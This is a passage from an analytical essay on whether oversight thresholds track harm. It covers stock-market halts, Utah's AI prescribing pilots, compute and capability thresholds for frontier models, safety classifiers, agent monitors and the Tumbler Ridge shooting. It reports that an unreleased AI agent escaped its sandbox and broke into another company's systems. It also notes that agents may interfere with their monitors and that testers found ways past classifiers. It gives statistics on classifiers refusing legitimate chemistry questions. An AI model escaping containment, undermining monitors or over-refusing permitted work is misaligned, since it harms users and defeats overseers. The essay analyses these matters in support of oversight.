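Suppose a fund's holdings are worth $50 a share, but few traders are active, so the best bid is $30 and the best offer is $52. If the band is 10 percent either side of the $41 midpoint, the fund can trade only between $36.90 and $45.10. A buyer willing to pay the correct price of $50 would then push the fund towards a pause. The price's return to normal would set off the trigger, and the pause would keep the price wrong for longer.

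Pausing trading in some shares can also disrupt the price of a fund that holds them. Traders use the share prices to value the fund, so without them the fund is harder to price and its own price may jump. The SEC preliminarily found that opening procedures and trading rules had made the volatility worse. People who sold at the steep discounts bore the cost, and the buyers gained.

The exchanges corrected the first reference price through a rule change called Amendment 10, which took effect on 18 July 2016. They also moved to harmonise their trading halts, because inconsistent responses had made the problem worse, according to Compliance Week's *Exchanges join forces to harmonize trading halts* (2016). They changed the index in less than 11 months, while Robodebt continued for nearly three years after the heavy criticism of 2016. The exchanges probably acted faster partly because they had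 precise records of every price and halt, and because powerful investors had lost money, though they also had a much simpler fault to repair.

### A hundred patients as a measure of safety

Utah is testing an AI system that prescribes acne treatments, and here the trigger reduces human oversight. The company Nolla Health offers adults creams and other topical treatments through an app. The system examines photographs of the face and structured medical data, and it can choose only from treatment plans approved in advance. It does not handle severe acne. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes three stages:

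1. For the first 100 patients, a physician approves each prescription before the patient receives it.
2. In the next stage, which covers 500 patients, the system issues prescriptions on its own and a physician reviews them afterwards, every day.
3. After that, a physician reviews a sample once a week.

The number of patients is the index, and it stands in for the system's safety. In this account, only that number determines when the pilot moves to the next stage, whatever the error rate. The state will still see some evidence of results. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) binds Nolla to a safety protocol and refers to mandatory reporting and "statistical validation" with outside auditors. But the state can collect such data without making the next stage depend on it.

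An earlier Utah pilot has a more explicit link to results. An AI system from Doctronic renews prescriptions for 192 drugs, and physicians review its output for the first 250 patients, according to *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026). The Utah Department of Commerce's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) requires Doctronic to report its system's performance against benchmarks in each of three phases, how often physicians agree with the system, and any patient harm the company learns of. Eleven of the 14 members of the state's medical licensing board still signed a letter in April 2026 raising concerns about the pilot, according to the department's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026).

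A count of patients has some value, because errors can only be found if there are cases to examine, but 100 cases are few. If physicians found no harmful prescriptions among them, the true rate could still be 3 percent, since at that rate a group of 100 would have none about one time in 20. Finding none in 500 cases would lower the limit to about 0.6 percent. Either rate might be acceptable if the worst outcome is a rash, but not if it is permanent injury. The count also doesn't measure how long patients have used the cream. If 100 people sign up in the first week, the pilot could reach its second stage before any of them has used it long enough to react badly.

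Making the change depend on agreement with physicians would help, but agreement is also an index. Nolla reports that clinicians agreed with more than 96 percent of its system's recommendations in real cases. Some of the disagreements may be harmless differences of opinion, and a physician who sees the same photographs and answers as the system can agree with a mistake. If a patient does not mention that she is pregnant, both may choose a cream that she should not use, and only a later check on the patient would reveal the error.

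Mistakes also become harder to undo with each stage. In the first, the physician can stop a bad prescription before it reaches the patient. In the second, the physician may find it the same day, but the patient may already have the cream. In the third, it may go unreviewed unless it falls into the weekly sample or the patient complains.

Patients bear the harm if review loosens too early, but the agreement gives Nolla a financial reason to find mistakes. The company's terms of service may not limit its liability for physical, medical or legal harm from the system's outputs.

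## Do the thresholds that trigger oversight of AI models track the danger they stand for?

Utah uses a count of patients to decide when an AI system needs less supervision. Governments and AI companies use other measurements to decide when a model needs more supervision, usually before its release. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to define the level at which severe risks become intolerable without further safeguards (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025, *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*). Most of the resulting thresholds, and the laws that followed, depend on either the amount of computation used to train a model or what the model can do.

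| Threshold | Index | Action | Target outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Training compute above 10²⁵ operations | Notice to the European Commission, risk assessment, incident reports | Large-scale harm to health, safety or rights |
| California's SB 53 | Training compute above 10²⁶ operations | Published safety framework (large developers), incident reports | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from one incident |
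| OpenAI's "Critical" cyber level | Ability to attack well-defended systems unaided | Safeguards during development and before release | Severe cyber harm |
| Google DeepMind's cyber level | Expected harm added by the model's help | Extra safeguards | Severe cyber harm |
| Anthropic's lower weapons threshold | Help to people with basic technical training | Extra safeguards | A catastrophic chemical or biological attack |

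### Counting the calculations in a training run

The usual unit of computing work is the floating-point operation, or FLOP, which is a single calculation. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, favour it as a trigger because it is objective and allows early action. A company can estimate a model's training compute before training begins:

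training compute = chips × operations per second per chip × share of that speed achieved × seconds

Neither the EU's nor California's computing threshold for AI oversight marks a point at which models are known to become dangerous. Suppose a company trains a general-purpose model for 30 days on 20,000 chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations a second but averaging 40 percent of that. Training would take about 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk above 10²⁵, so this model would fall under the EU's stricter rules. It would not reach California's threshold of 10²⁶. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, uses the same threshold as California.

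Al Ramiah and colleagues acknowledge that any fixed threshold goes out of date as algorithms improve. If the compute needed for a given ability halved every year, a model that takes 2 × 10²⁵ operations to train today could be matched in two years with about 5 × 10²⁴. The new model would be just as dangerous but would fall below the EU threshold.

Training compute also excludes the computation a model uses after training. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) cites tests in which AI agents attacked a simulated company network. Raising each agent's limit from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes) improved results by up to 59 percent, with no sign of levelling off. A user who pays for a longer attempt therefore gets a more dangerous attacker, even though the model's training compute is unchanged.

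Thresholds can also miss dangerous narrow models. Biological design tools, which predict or propose the structure of proteins, can help with parts of weapons work that a chatbot handles badly. These tools can be far smaller than a leading chatbot, and the EU threshold covers only general-purpose models anyway. Raman and colleagues warn that focusing on the largest models can draw attention away from small, specialised ones.

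A compute threshold can also trigger oversight needlessly, because a developer can use 10²⁵ operations to train a model that turns out to be mediocre or good only at harmless work. As chips improve, more developers can afford to exceed the threshold with models that are no longer near the frontier. A fixed threshold can therefore miss more dangerous models while also triggering needless oversight of more harmless ones.

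The European Commission can revise its figure without a full vote of Parliament. Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest lowering the limit whenever a new model matches earlier performance with less compute. Another option is to define the threshold relative to the best models, as *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) does when it calls a general-purpose system "frontier" if its performance is no more than a year behind the state of the art. That definition stays current as models improve, but it shares a weakness with Malawi's drought benchmark, which compared each season with the dry years before it. A model can drop out of the category because others have overtaken it, even though it is as dangerous as before.

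### When a crude filter is good enough

Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, accept that compute can be a poor proxy for risk but defend it as a trigger for requirements that place little burden on developers. If crossing the threshold only obliges a developer to register a model, registering a harmless one adds some needless paperwork, but regulators learn who is building the most advanced systems. Casper and his colleagues would want a careful comparison of costs and benefits for rules that restrict how developers may deploy a model. Even for those rules, they argue, compute and cost may be the only workable proxies until governments can test models well themselves.

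The strongest case for compute thresholds is that they can prompt a closer look, much as an insurer might send an adjuster to a farm after a low rainfall reading. This approach handles false alarms better than misses. A team that trains a small, dangerous model never has to register, so the regulator has no reason to inspect it. Some oversight is still better than none, as long as officials don't assume that an unregistered model is safe.

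The case also weakens as the action becomes more severe. Al Ramiah and colleagues want a worldwide "Compute Pause Button" that would stop training runs above a limit. They prefer compute to tests of dangerous abilities because a test can find only the dangers somebody thought to look for. That is an advantage, but stopping a harmless run would cancel a useful model, which is a much greater loss than having to fill in an unnecessary form.

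A company can use both kinds of index. OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* to comply with the law, and that framework depends on legal compute thresholds. The company also has a separate *Preparedness Framework*, which doesn't depend on those thresholds and sets out OpenAI's own approach to severe risks.

### What a model can do, or the harm it might add

Companies try to make their thresholds track the danger more closely by looking at the finished model. Anterola and colleagues compared how three leading companies word their cyberattack thresholds and found two kinds of threshold and one gap.

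OpenAI's thresholds depend on capability. A model reaches "High" if, for example, it can automate whole cyber operations against reasonably well-defended targets. It reaches "Critical" if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or if it can, given only a general goal, plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets. This wording dates from April 2025, and OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) repeats the Critical definition.

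Google DeepMind's threshold depends on whether the model's help would cause "additional expected harm at severe scale". The phrase comes from the third version of its framework, which the company announced in September 2025 (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) and updated in April 2026.

Anthropic had no cyber threshold when Anterola and colleagues published their comparison in July 2026. It had described such a threshold as not yet clear in an earlier version of its policy, and it dropped the category in version 3.0, from February 2026.

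The difference between capability and expected harm is easiest to see in the formula that Anterola and colleagues use for each type of attack:

expected harm = attempts per year × chance of success × harm per success

Suppose criminals make 1,000 attempts a year on some type of business, succeed 2 percent of the time and cause $500,000 of damage with each success. The expected harm is $10 million a year. With a new model's help, they make 1,200 attempts and succeed 3 percent of the time, so the expected harm rises to $18 million, and the model has added $8 million. If the developer sells access only to vetted customers, and this cuts criminal use to a tenth, the model adds $0.8 million. A capability threshold gives the same result in both cases, because the model's capabilities are the same.

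Expected harm is therefore closer to the target outcome, but someone has to estimate it. Anterola and colleagues estimate that public access to a model as capable as Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview would add $67.9 billion of cyber harm a year. They start from a worldwide total of about $500 billion, which could plausibly be anything from $100 billion to $1 trillion, and acknowledge that they chose most of the other inputs themselves. The estimate leaves out any help the model gives defenders.

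Anterola and colleagues compare their estimate of $67.9 billion in harm from public access with the $1 billion in California's law, and conclude that public access is far above that figure even at the low end of their range. They calculate that restrictions would have to cut exposure to about 1.5 percent of the public level to bring the harm under $1 billion. But California's figure refers to one incident, while about 73 percent of the $67.9 billion comes from phishing and other common crime. A model could therefore score very badly on this index without contributing to a catastrophe. The paper acknowledges the mismatch and uses the $1 billion only as a rough reference.

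### One test, two companies

Two models released in April 2026 show how much it matters whose threshold applies. The UK's AI Security Institute runs a simulated company network that takes 32 steps to break into, and no model had completed all of them before 2026.

| | OpenAI's GPT-5.5 | Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Complete attacks | 2 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| Company's cyber threshold | High | None |
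| Formal result | Safeguards and restricted access for advanced work | No threshold to cross |

The model that did better on the test triggered nothing under Anthropic's policy, so there was no written commitment that outsiders could check. Anthropic may still have taken precautions when releasing it, since a company can restrict a model without being obliged to.

Anterola and colleagues propose a shared minimum to close such gaps. A model would trigger extra safeguards if it could complete the attack at all within 100 million tokens. To prevent a single noisy result from triggering them, the lower end of a confidence interval for the success rate must be above zero. However, the interval they chose, Clopper–Pearson, has a lower end above zero whenever there is at least one success, so one lucky run would still be enough.

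The result of a test also depends on the number of attempts. A model that succeeds 5 percent of the time has a 40 percent chance of at least one success in ten attempts and a 92 percent chance in fifty, so a ten-attempt test would usually miss an ability that a fifty-attempt test would usually catch. Anterola and colleagues want testers to fix the number in advance, which stops a company from choosing it after seeing the results, but somebody still has to decide how many attempts are enough.

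A simulated network also differs from a real one. A test on it covers a long attack from start to finish, so it is better evidence than a quiz, but a model's success rate there is not the rate at which criminals would succeed against working companies.

### Biology scores and 153 novices

The companies' lower thresholds for biological weapons all concern help for people with limited expertise or resources. Sophisticated biological attacks have been too rare for evaluators to check these thresholds against a record of attacks, so evaluators rely on written tests and on trials in which people try to do part of the work.

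*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest such trial. The researchers recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience and gave them 39 four-hour sessions between June and August 2025. They randomly assigned 77 to have access to the internet and the leading models of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other 76 to have the internet alone. The models ran without safety classifiers, the filters that can block dangerous answers. Using a harmless virus, participants had to work out for themselves how to do tasks that resemble the steps of making a virus from a known genetic sequence.

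| | AI models and internet | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) |
| Completed the cell culture task | 68.8% | 55.3% |

Neither difference was statistically significant. Among the 128 participants who attended nearly every session, the models did significantly improve success at growing cells, from 62.5 to 79.7 percent. People with access to the models also got further through the work at 21 of 22 recorded steps, although they were no more likely to finish.

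The same models looked much more dangerous on a benchmark. On the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions about practical laboratory problems, experts score about 22 percent. Anterola and colleagues put Claude Opus 4 at about 35 percent and GPT-5 at about 41. The participants had access to Opus 4 throughout and GPT-5 for the last two weeks. As a precaution, Anthropic had treated Opus 4 as crossing its lower weapons threshold, and OpenAI treated GPT-5 as High capability in biology.

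Hong and colleagues suggest several reasons for the gap. Experts write the test questions in technical language, whereas a novice may not know what to ask and may not notice a wrong answer. The models often produced incorrect DNA sequences for the cloning task. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because manual skills are easier to learn by watching someone.

The trial is too small to establish that the two companies' thresholds triggered oversight needlessly. So few people finished the core tasks that the trial had only a 36 percent chance of detecting a true doubling of the odds of success. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that the models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. These results make a very large effect unlikely, but they don't rule out one that a security agency would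 care about.

The trial also tested only part of the outcome that the thresholds stand for. Participants did not have to acquire materials, set up a laboratory or combine the steps into one project, and nobody studied how they would have used a weapon. Even a low completion rate may therefore overstate what a novice could achieve alone. But a determined group could have more time, more skill and better equipment than the volunteers.

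A high test score can mean little extra danger because an attack has several stages and must succeed at all of them. Anterola and colleagues estimate the overall chance of success by multiplying the chances at each stage. If novices would already get through the planning stage half the time, perfect help with planning can at most double their overall chance. Written tests mostly cover planning and troubleshooting, but the physical stages are what hold people back, and there is no agreed way to test how much a model helps with several of them. Where people can choose between several routes through a stage, though, that stage is easier to get through than the difficulty of any one route suggests.

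These results are already old. By April 2026, GPT-5.5 scored about 52 percent on the virology test. Anterola and colleagues describe systems that guide laboratory work through smart glasses and robots, which could supply some of the practical demonstration that the volunteers got from YouTube. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as a worst-case estimate for newer models. Their result is stronger evidence that test scores can overstate practical help than that today's models offer little help.

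In Anthropic's own trials with experts, Opus 4 raised their scores for written laboratory plans by a factor of 1.82, and Opus 4.5 by 1.97, just short of the factor of 2 that Anthropic had set in advance as a warning sign. The next model, Opus 4.6, seemed slightly less helpful. The samples were small and the published figures had no margins of error, so we can infer almost nothing about danger from the difference between 1.97 and 2.

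### Who decides whether the line has been crossed

Many AI thresholds are sentences that somebody has to interpret, unlike the number from a rain gauge. Anthropic's upper weapons threshold concerns significant help to expert teams seeking weapons far more destructive than past catastrophes. In April 2026 the company wrote that, taken "at face value", the wording would cover Claude Opus 4.7 and "many models already". It judged that the literal reading did not match the risk it had in mind and concluded that the model had not crossed the threshold. It also said it would probably revise the text. In November, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), Anthropic decided that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the threshold either.

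Anthropic may well be right about the risk, and a badly worded threshold can trigger safeguards that make no one safer. But Anthropic would bear the cost of those safeguards, and it decided what the threshold's wording meant after it knew how the model had performed. An insurer that redefined drought after a dry season would have a similar conflict of interest and would struggle to keep its customers.

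On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that an unreleased model, Astra, had reached its Critical threshold for cyber capability. It paused any internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, concluded that the model met the threshold. Astra had scored 100 percent on a test of writing attacks for known flaws. Because it might have seen those flaws in training, OpenAI built a second test from newer ones, and Astra found two previously unknown flaws while taking it. In expert-led assessments, it also broke out of a well-defended browser and took full control of a well-defended operating system.

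The definition requires attacks on "many" critical systems, so a stricter reader could have asked for more examples. On the test built from newer flaws, OpenAI found that Astra ran code of its choice on the target far more often than GPT-5.6 Sol, which it had rated High, and with far less output. That shows a large gain in ability, but not that the gain is enough for a Critical rating. Astra's figures reflect the wider access that OpenAI's Daybreak Blue programme gives defenders, not the default version of the model.

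### What happens after a model crosses it

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* allows the release of a model rated Critical if its safeguards are sufficient. Models rated High or Critical need these safeguards before release, and Critical models also need them during development. An internal group recommends which safeguards are sufficient, and the company's leaders can accept or reject its advice. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), the company released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, 27 days after first reporting that it could not rule out a Critical rating.

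The best-known pause in this period had a different cause. OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity test. OpenAI then stopped some of its most advanced training for two weeks, including some of Astra's, and held back a larger run until 28 August. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) attributes the pause to an unreleased model that escaped its sandbox, or closed test environment.

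Astra was not involved, and OpenAI had not rated any earlier model Critical, so a model without the top rating harmed another company. The threshold did not necessarily fail, because the Critical level is meant for severe harm and a break-in at one company is much less than that. But the incident shows that a model can be dangerous to other companies well before it reaches the highest threshold.

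The safeguards that follow a rating have drawbacks even when the rating is correct. OpenAI reports that Astra refuses 91.5 percent of forbidden requests in tests that try to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. It also warns that its safety checks will sometimes slow or stop legitimate work, including some with no obvious connection to cybersecurity. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) points out that the restrictions will block some work by agencies and businesses to fix their own weaknesses. Some of the people the threshold is supposed to protect therefore lose access.

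Oversight can also depend on something other than danger. When OpenAI revised its framework in April 2025, Fortune (2025) reported that the company would consider releasing a critical-risk model if a rival had already released a similar one. A second dangerous model may add less harm than the first, but the rule makes a competitor's decision part of the trigger, and the competitor may have misjudged the risk.

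In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its commitments to pause unilaterally, according to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026). Anterola and colleagues quote the company's view that safety is "a collective action problem", in which the overall risk depends on several developers. If one company stops and the others continue, the danger may hardly change. But every company can make the same argument, and if all of them accept it, no threshold will make any of them stop.

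According to Anterola and colleagues, California's SB 53 penalises a developer for failing to follow its own safety framework, but not for failing to meet a standard shared with others. The law therefore does little to stop a developer from reducing its risk of penalties by promising less.

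## How well do automatic alarms on running AI systems track harm?

Most of the thresholds in the previous section apply before a company releases a model. Once people are using it, other triggers respond to what they type and what AI agents do. A safety classifier may block a request or pass it to a less capable model. The company may ban the user, tell the police or a parent, or pause an agent mid-task. In each case the index measures text or behaviour, while the target outcome would often happen weeks later and far from the computer.

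### How a score becomes a refusal

Anthropic uses classifiers to stop its models from helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, describe a version that checks each exchange (the user's message and the model's answer) in stages:

1. While the model writes its answer, a small program called a probe reads the model's internal activity and estimates how likely the exchange is to be harmful.
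2. If the estimate passes a low threshold, a separate language model reads the message and the answer together.
3. The system combines the two scores, and if the result passes another threshold, it refuses.

The designers trained the probe on averages over neighbouring words, because otherwise a single odd word could get a whole answer flagged. Many false alarms are acceptable at the low threshold in step 2, since crossing it only leads to a closer check. In an earlier version without the probe, about 10 percent of traffic went on to that check.

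For several of their tests, Cunningham and colleagues set the refusal threshold at the score where the classifier would flag 0.1 percent of WildChat, a collection of ordinary chatbot conversations. This fixed the rate of refusals in ordinary use, and the share of dangerous requests that got through depended on it. The hospital study of sepsis alerts instead fixed the share of cases caught and accepted the resulting false alarms.

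### Ninety right alarms in 5,090

Suppose an AI service handles one million sessions, and in 100 of them the user is preparing an attack. The classifier catches 90 percent of these and raises a false alarm in 0.5 percent of the rest. These numbers are invented.

| | Harmful sessions | Harmless sessions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Alarm** | 90 | 5,000 | 5,090 |
| **No alarm** | 10 | 994,900 | 994,910 |

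Only 90 of the 5,090 alarms (1.8 percent) are right, because harm is so rare. The classifier is still excellent, since harm is 177 times as common among the flagged sessions as among all sessions. The same ratio for the sepsis alerts was between 3 and 11.

Catching more of the harmful sessions would hardly raise the share of alarms that are correct. Even if the classifier caught all 100, that share would still be just under 2 percent. Cutting the false-alarm rate to a tenth of its current level would raise the share to 15 percent. For half of the alarms to be correct, the classifier could flag only about one in 11,000 harmless sessions.

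The share of alarms that are right also depends on the data the developers use to measure it. If they test this classifier on a set of examples of which half are harmful, 99.4 percent of its alarms will be right. A company could truthfully publish that figure even if 98 percent of the people flagged for its staff to review in actual use had done nothing wrong.

The ten misses are harder to study than the false alarms. They are scattered among 994,910 sessions that set off no alarm, so a person reading those sessions at random would read about 100,000 for each miss found. Unless the company learns of the harm in some other way, it will not know that it missed anything.

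### The best threshold depends on what the alarm does

A lower threshold catches more harm and bothers more innocent people. We can compare thresholds by adding up the cost of both errors:

total cost = misses × cost of a miss + needless firings × cost of a needless firing

Suppose a miss costs $10,000 and a correct alarm prevents that entire loss. A false alarm costs $1 if the system only answers more cautiously, $10 if it refuses the request, $200 if it bans the user and $5,000 if it sends the police to someone's home. The last four columns give the total cost in thousands of dollars.

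| Threshold score | Harmful sessions caught | False alarms | Cautious answer | Refusal | Ban | Police visit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 98 | 50,000 | **70** | 520 | 10,020 | 250,020 |
| 80 | 90 | 5,000 | 105 | **150** | 1,100 | 25,100 |
| 95 | 60 | 500 | 401 | 405 | **500** | 2,900 |
| No alarm | 0 | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | **1,000** |

The best threshold rises from 60 to 95 as the action becomes more severe, even though the classifier is the same in every column. Automatic bans at a score of 80 would do more damage than having no alarm, and so would automatic police visits at any of the three thresholds.

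The same reasoning gives a rule for a single session. If N is the cost of a needless firing and M is the harm that a correct one prevents, the action is worth taking when

chance of harm > N / (N + M)

The required chance is 0.1 percent for a refusal, 2 percent for a ban and 33 percent for a police visit. M counts only the harm that the action prevents. If four in five banned users opened another account and carried on, M for a ban would fall to $2,000 and the required chance would rise from 2 to 9 percent.

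The stakes matter just as much. If a miss cost $10 million, the best threshold for police visits would be 80, which would mean 5,000 needless visits for 90 useful ones. Few people would accept that, and the police could not handle the volume. With more reports, officers would have less time for each, so a correct report would prevent less harm.

OpenAI has moved towards graded responses of this kind. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026), which summarises a company post of 30 October, reports that ChatGPT will answer more cautiously when a user's recent chats contain warning signs of violence. Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI To Limit Weapons Information For Teens on ChatGPT in Violence-Prevention Push* (2026) reports that ChatGPT will also be able to end a conversation in which someone seems to be fixating on violence, and that OpenAI may temporarily pause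 the account after several such chats.

Other limits in the same post apply without any warning sign. ChatGPT will give everyone, including historians, less detail about past mass attacks, whatever their age or reason for asking. OpenAI is also working on stricter limits for anyone it predicts is under 18. Predicted age is an index too, so those limits will needlessly restrict adults whom the system mistakes for teenagers.

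### What the published error rates measure

Companies publish some figures on how their safeguards perform, but they measure them against text and not against harm.

| Safeguard | Result | What the result was measured against |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's earlier classifiers | Refused 0.38% of real traffic | Nothing; a count of refusals |
| Anthropic's newer classifiers | Flagged 0.05% of real traffic | Nothing; a count of flags |
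| Anthropic's earlier classifiers | False alarms on 1.50% of questions from a general chemistry test | Exam questions assumed harmless |
| Anthropic's earlier classifiers | False alarms on 26.05% of questions from a harder chemistry test | Exam questions assumed harmless |
| Anthropic's newer classifiers | No tester got detailed answers to all eight forbidden questions | Scoring rubrics |
| OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra | Refused 91.5% of forbidden cyber requests | Test prompts |

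The fall from 0.38 to 0.05 percent helps users because it means 500 interruptions per million exchanges instead of 3,800. According to Cunningham and colleagues, the higher rate had made the earlier system hard to use. But 0.05 percent is the share of traffic that the system flags, and some of those flags may be correct. If 100 exchanges in a million came from people building weapons, at least 400 of the 500 flags would be false, and if only one did, at least 499 would be false.

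Averages over all traffic also hide who gets the false alarms. The two chemistry figures come from *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), by Sharma and colleagues. The harder test used GPQA, a set of advanced science questions. A chemist asking questions at that level could expect a false alarm about one time in four, while most users would hardly ever see one. This is the clearest measurement of false alarms on legitimate work, though it uses exam questions and doesn't count the hours people lose. Larger classifiers generally raised fewer false alarms at the same level of protection, so Sharma and colleagues expect the problem to shrink.

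Anthropic estimates misses by paying testers to look for ways past the classifiers. Language models write a rubric for each forbidden question and grade the answers. An answer counts as harmful if it meets at least half as many of the criteria as an answer from an unprotected model. Testers found 13 serious failures in 695,000 attempts against an earlier system, and two in 226,000 against a newer one that reads messages and answers together. Cunningham and colleagues regard the newer design as substantially more robust, but at the old rate testers would be expected to find only about four failures in 226,000 attempts, so finding two could easily be luck.

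The result also depends on who does the testing. Paid testers found no method that worked on all eight questions against a later two-stage version, but experts outside the programme found one after much effort. Someone with a detailed answer would still have more to do to make a weapon. The rubric may count an answer as harmful even if a novice, like those in the laboratory trial, could do little with it, and it does not measure how much an expert would gain.

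### Pausing an agent

The same arithmetic applies to an agent's monitor, but a long task creates many chances for error. If an agent takes 1,000 harmless steps and the monitor raises a false alarm on 0.1 percent of such steps, the chance of at least one needless pause is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63 percent, assuming the errors are independent. An error rate that would be acceptable in a chat would therefore interrupt most jobs of this length.

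Developers can respond by checking a suspicious step more carefully before stopping anything. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes four automated layers for the company's internal agents: probes, a model that reviews activity, an agent that investigates, and a further automated investigation. Human responders come after these. If the later layers cleared 95 percent of the false alarms in our example, the chance of a needless pause would fall to about 5 percent.

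But those checks take time. The system can pause the agent while they run, which slows many harmless steps, or it can let the agent continue and risk detecting a deletion only after the data is gone. The right choice depends on whether anyone can undo the step. The system could reasonably pause the agent before a payment or a deletion but let it keep reading files.

Harm by an agent is easier to observe than harm by a person who once used a chatbot. A company can inspect its own servers to see whether data left its systems. OpenAI tests its monitors on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, and it audits current internal traffic. Recorded incidents include only those that somebody noticed, so an audit can make up for this gap only if it also covers activity that set off no alarm. An agent may also interfere with its monitor, which would make good test results a less reliable guide to how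 the monitor performs in use.

### Tumbler Ridge

On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old killed eight people and injured about 25 in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, according to police cited in Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026). OpenAI had banned the attacker's ChatGPT account in June 2025 and had not told the police.

OpenAI explained its decision in a letter to Canada's AI minister from its vice president of global policy, O'Leary (2026). An automated system had detected the Tumbler Ridge suspect's account, and staff then considered whether the user had broken the rules and whether to contact the police. They banned the account but did not refer the case to the police because they saw no "credible and imminent planning", the standard for a referral. About a dozen employees had debated the case after the user described scenarios of gun violence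 over several days, according to Wall Street Journal reporting summarised in Particle.news' *OpenAI Banned Tumbler Ridge Suspect's ChatGPT Account in 2025, Didn't Alert Police*.

The classifier worked, but the rule for telling the police failed because it used the explicitness of a plan to judge danger. Someone can intend to kill without typing a victim, a weapon and a date into a chatbot. O'Leary accepts this in her letter and says OpenAI now allows for a user who never mentions the target, means and timing of an attack. The company also consults mental health and behavioural experts on difficult cases. She writes that it would have referred the account under the new criteria.

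According to the letter, that work began "several months ago". That was probably before the attack, and if so, checking earlier bans against the new criteria might have brought the case up again in time. O'Leary mentions no such check.

The ban achieved little. OpenAI has a system for spotting banned users who return, but it found the attacker's second account only after the attacker's name became public. In November 2026, *Report alleges ChatGPT gave Tumbler Ridge advice on making 3D-printed weapons* (Joveski, 2026) described new allegations that ChatGPT had advised the attacker on 3D-printed weapon accessories in the months before the shooting. If those conversations took place after June, the ban had failed to end the attacker's access and had cut the link between the attacker and the earlier warning.

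OpenAI also promised to set up direct contacts with the Canadian police, get better at recognising users who return after a ban, and periodically reassess the thresholds of its automated detectors. Its general policy, in *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), still reserves police reports for an "imminent and credible risk" to others. The wording of the standard has barely changed, but staff can now accept less explicit evidence that a case meets it.

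Provincial officials, who met OpenAI the day after the Tumbler Ridge shooting, complained that the company had not mentioned the flagged chats, according to Particle.news. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised in April for not alerting the police. Futurism's *Too Little, Too Late* pointed out that the company's statement of its safety policy a few days later did not mention Tumbler Ridge. British Columbia has since sued OpenAI in California for failing to warn the police, according to Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Knew of Alarming Chats Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting* (2026). The province's attorney general has also asked for a change to Canada's Criminal Code to make AI companies accountable, according to iNFOnews.ca's *B.C. attorney general seeks Criminal Code change* (2026).

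OpenAI is challenging an order from British Columbia's privacy commissioner to produce documents about the shooting, according to paNOW's *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026). Outsiders would need to read the conversations to judge whether the staff misread alarming messages or correctly applied a bad standard.

They would also need to know how many other accounts looked the same in June 2025 but belonged to people who never hurt anyone. In hindsight, OpenAI clearly should have reported this account, but a rule that catches it will also catch those others. O'Leary's letter does not include their number. There might be ten or ten thousand, and the case for the new criteria is much stronger if there are ten.

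### What a report to the police costs

One reason for a high standard is the risk to those other users. According to CGTN (2026), an OpenAI spokesperson said the company weighs privacy against public safety and wants to avoid the unintended consequences of overly broad referrals. People write about violence because they are following the news, working on a novel or furious with a relative. A mistaken report could bring armed officers to any of them. It could also discourage people with violent thoughts from talking about them, when a conversation might have calmed them or led them to a doctor.

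The reply is that people can usually recover from a needless police visit, whereas eight deaths are irreversible. This argument is strong if preventing the deaths takes one needless visit, and weaker if it takes thousands. It also matters what officers do with a report. If they telephone the family and ask a few questions, a needless report does little harm and OpenAI can send more of them. If they make an arrest, OpenAI needs to be much surer before reporting. OpenAI controls the threshold but not the police response, which may differ between countries.

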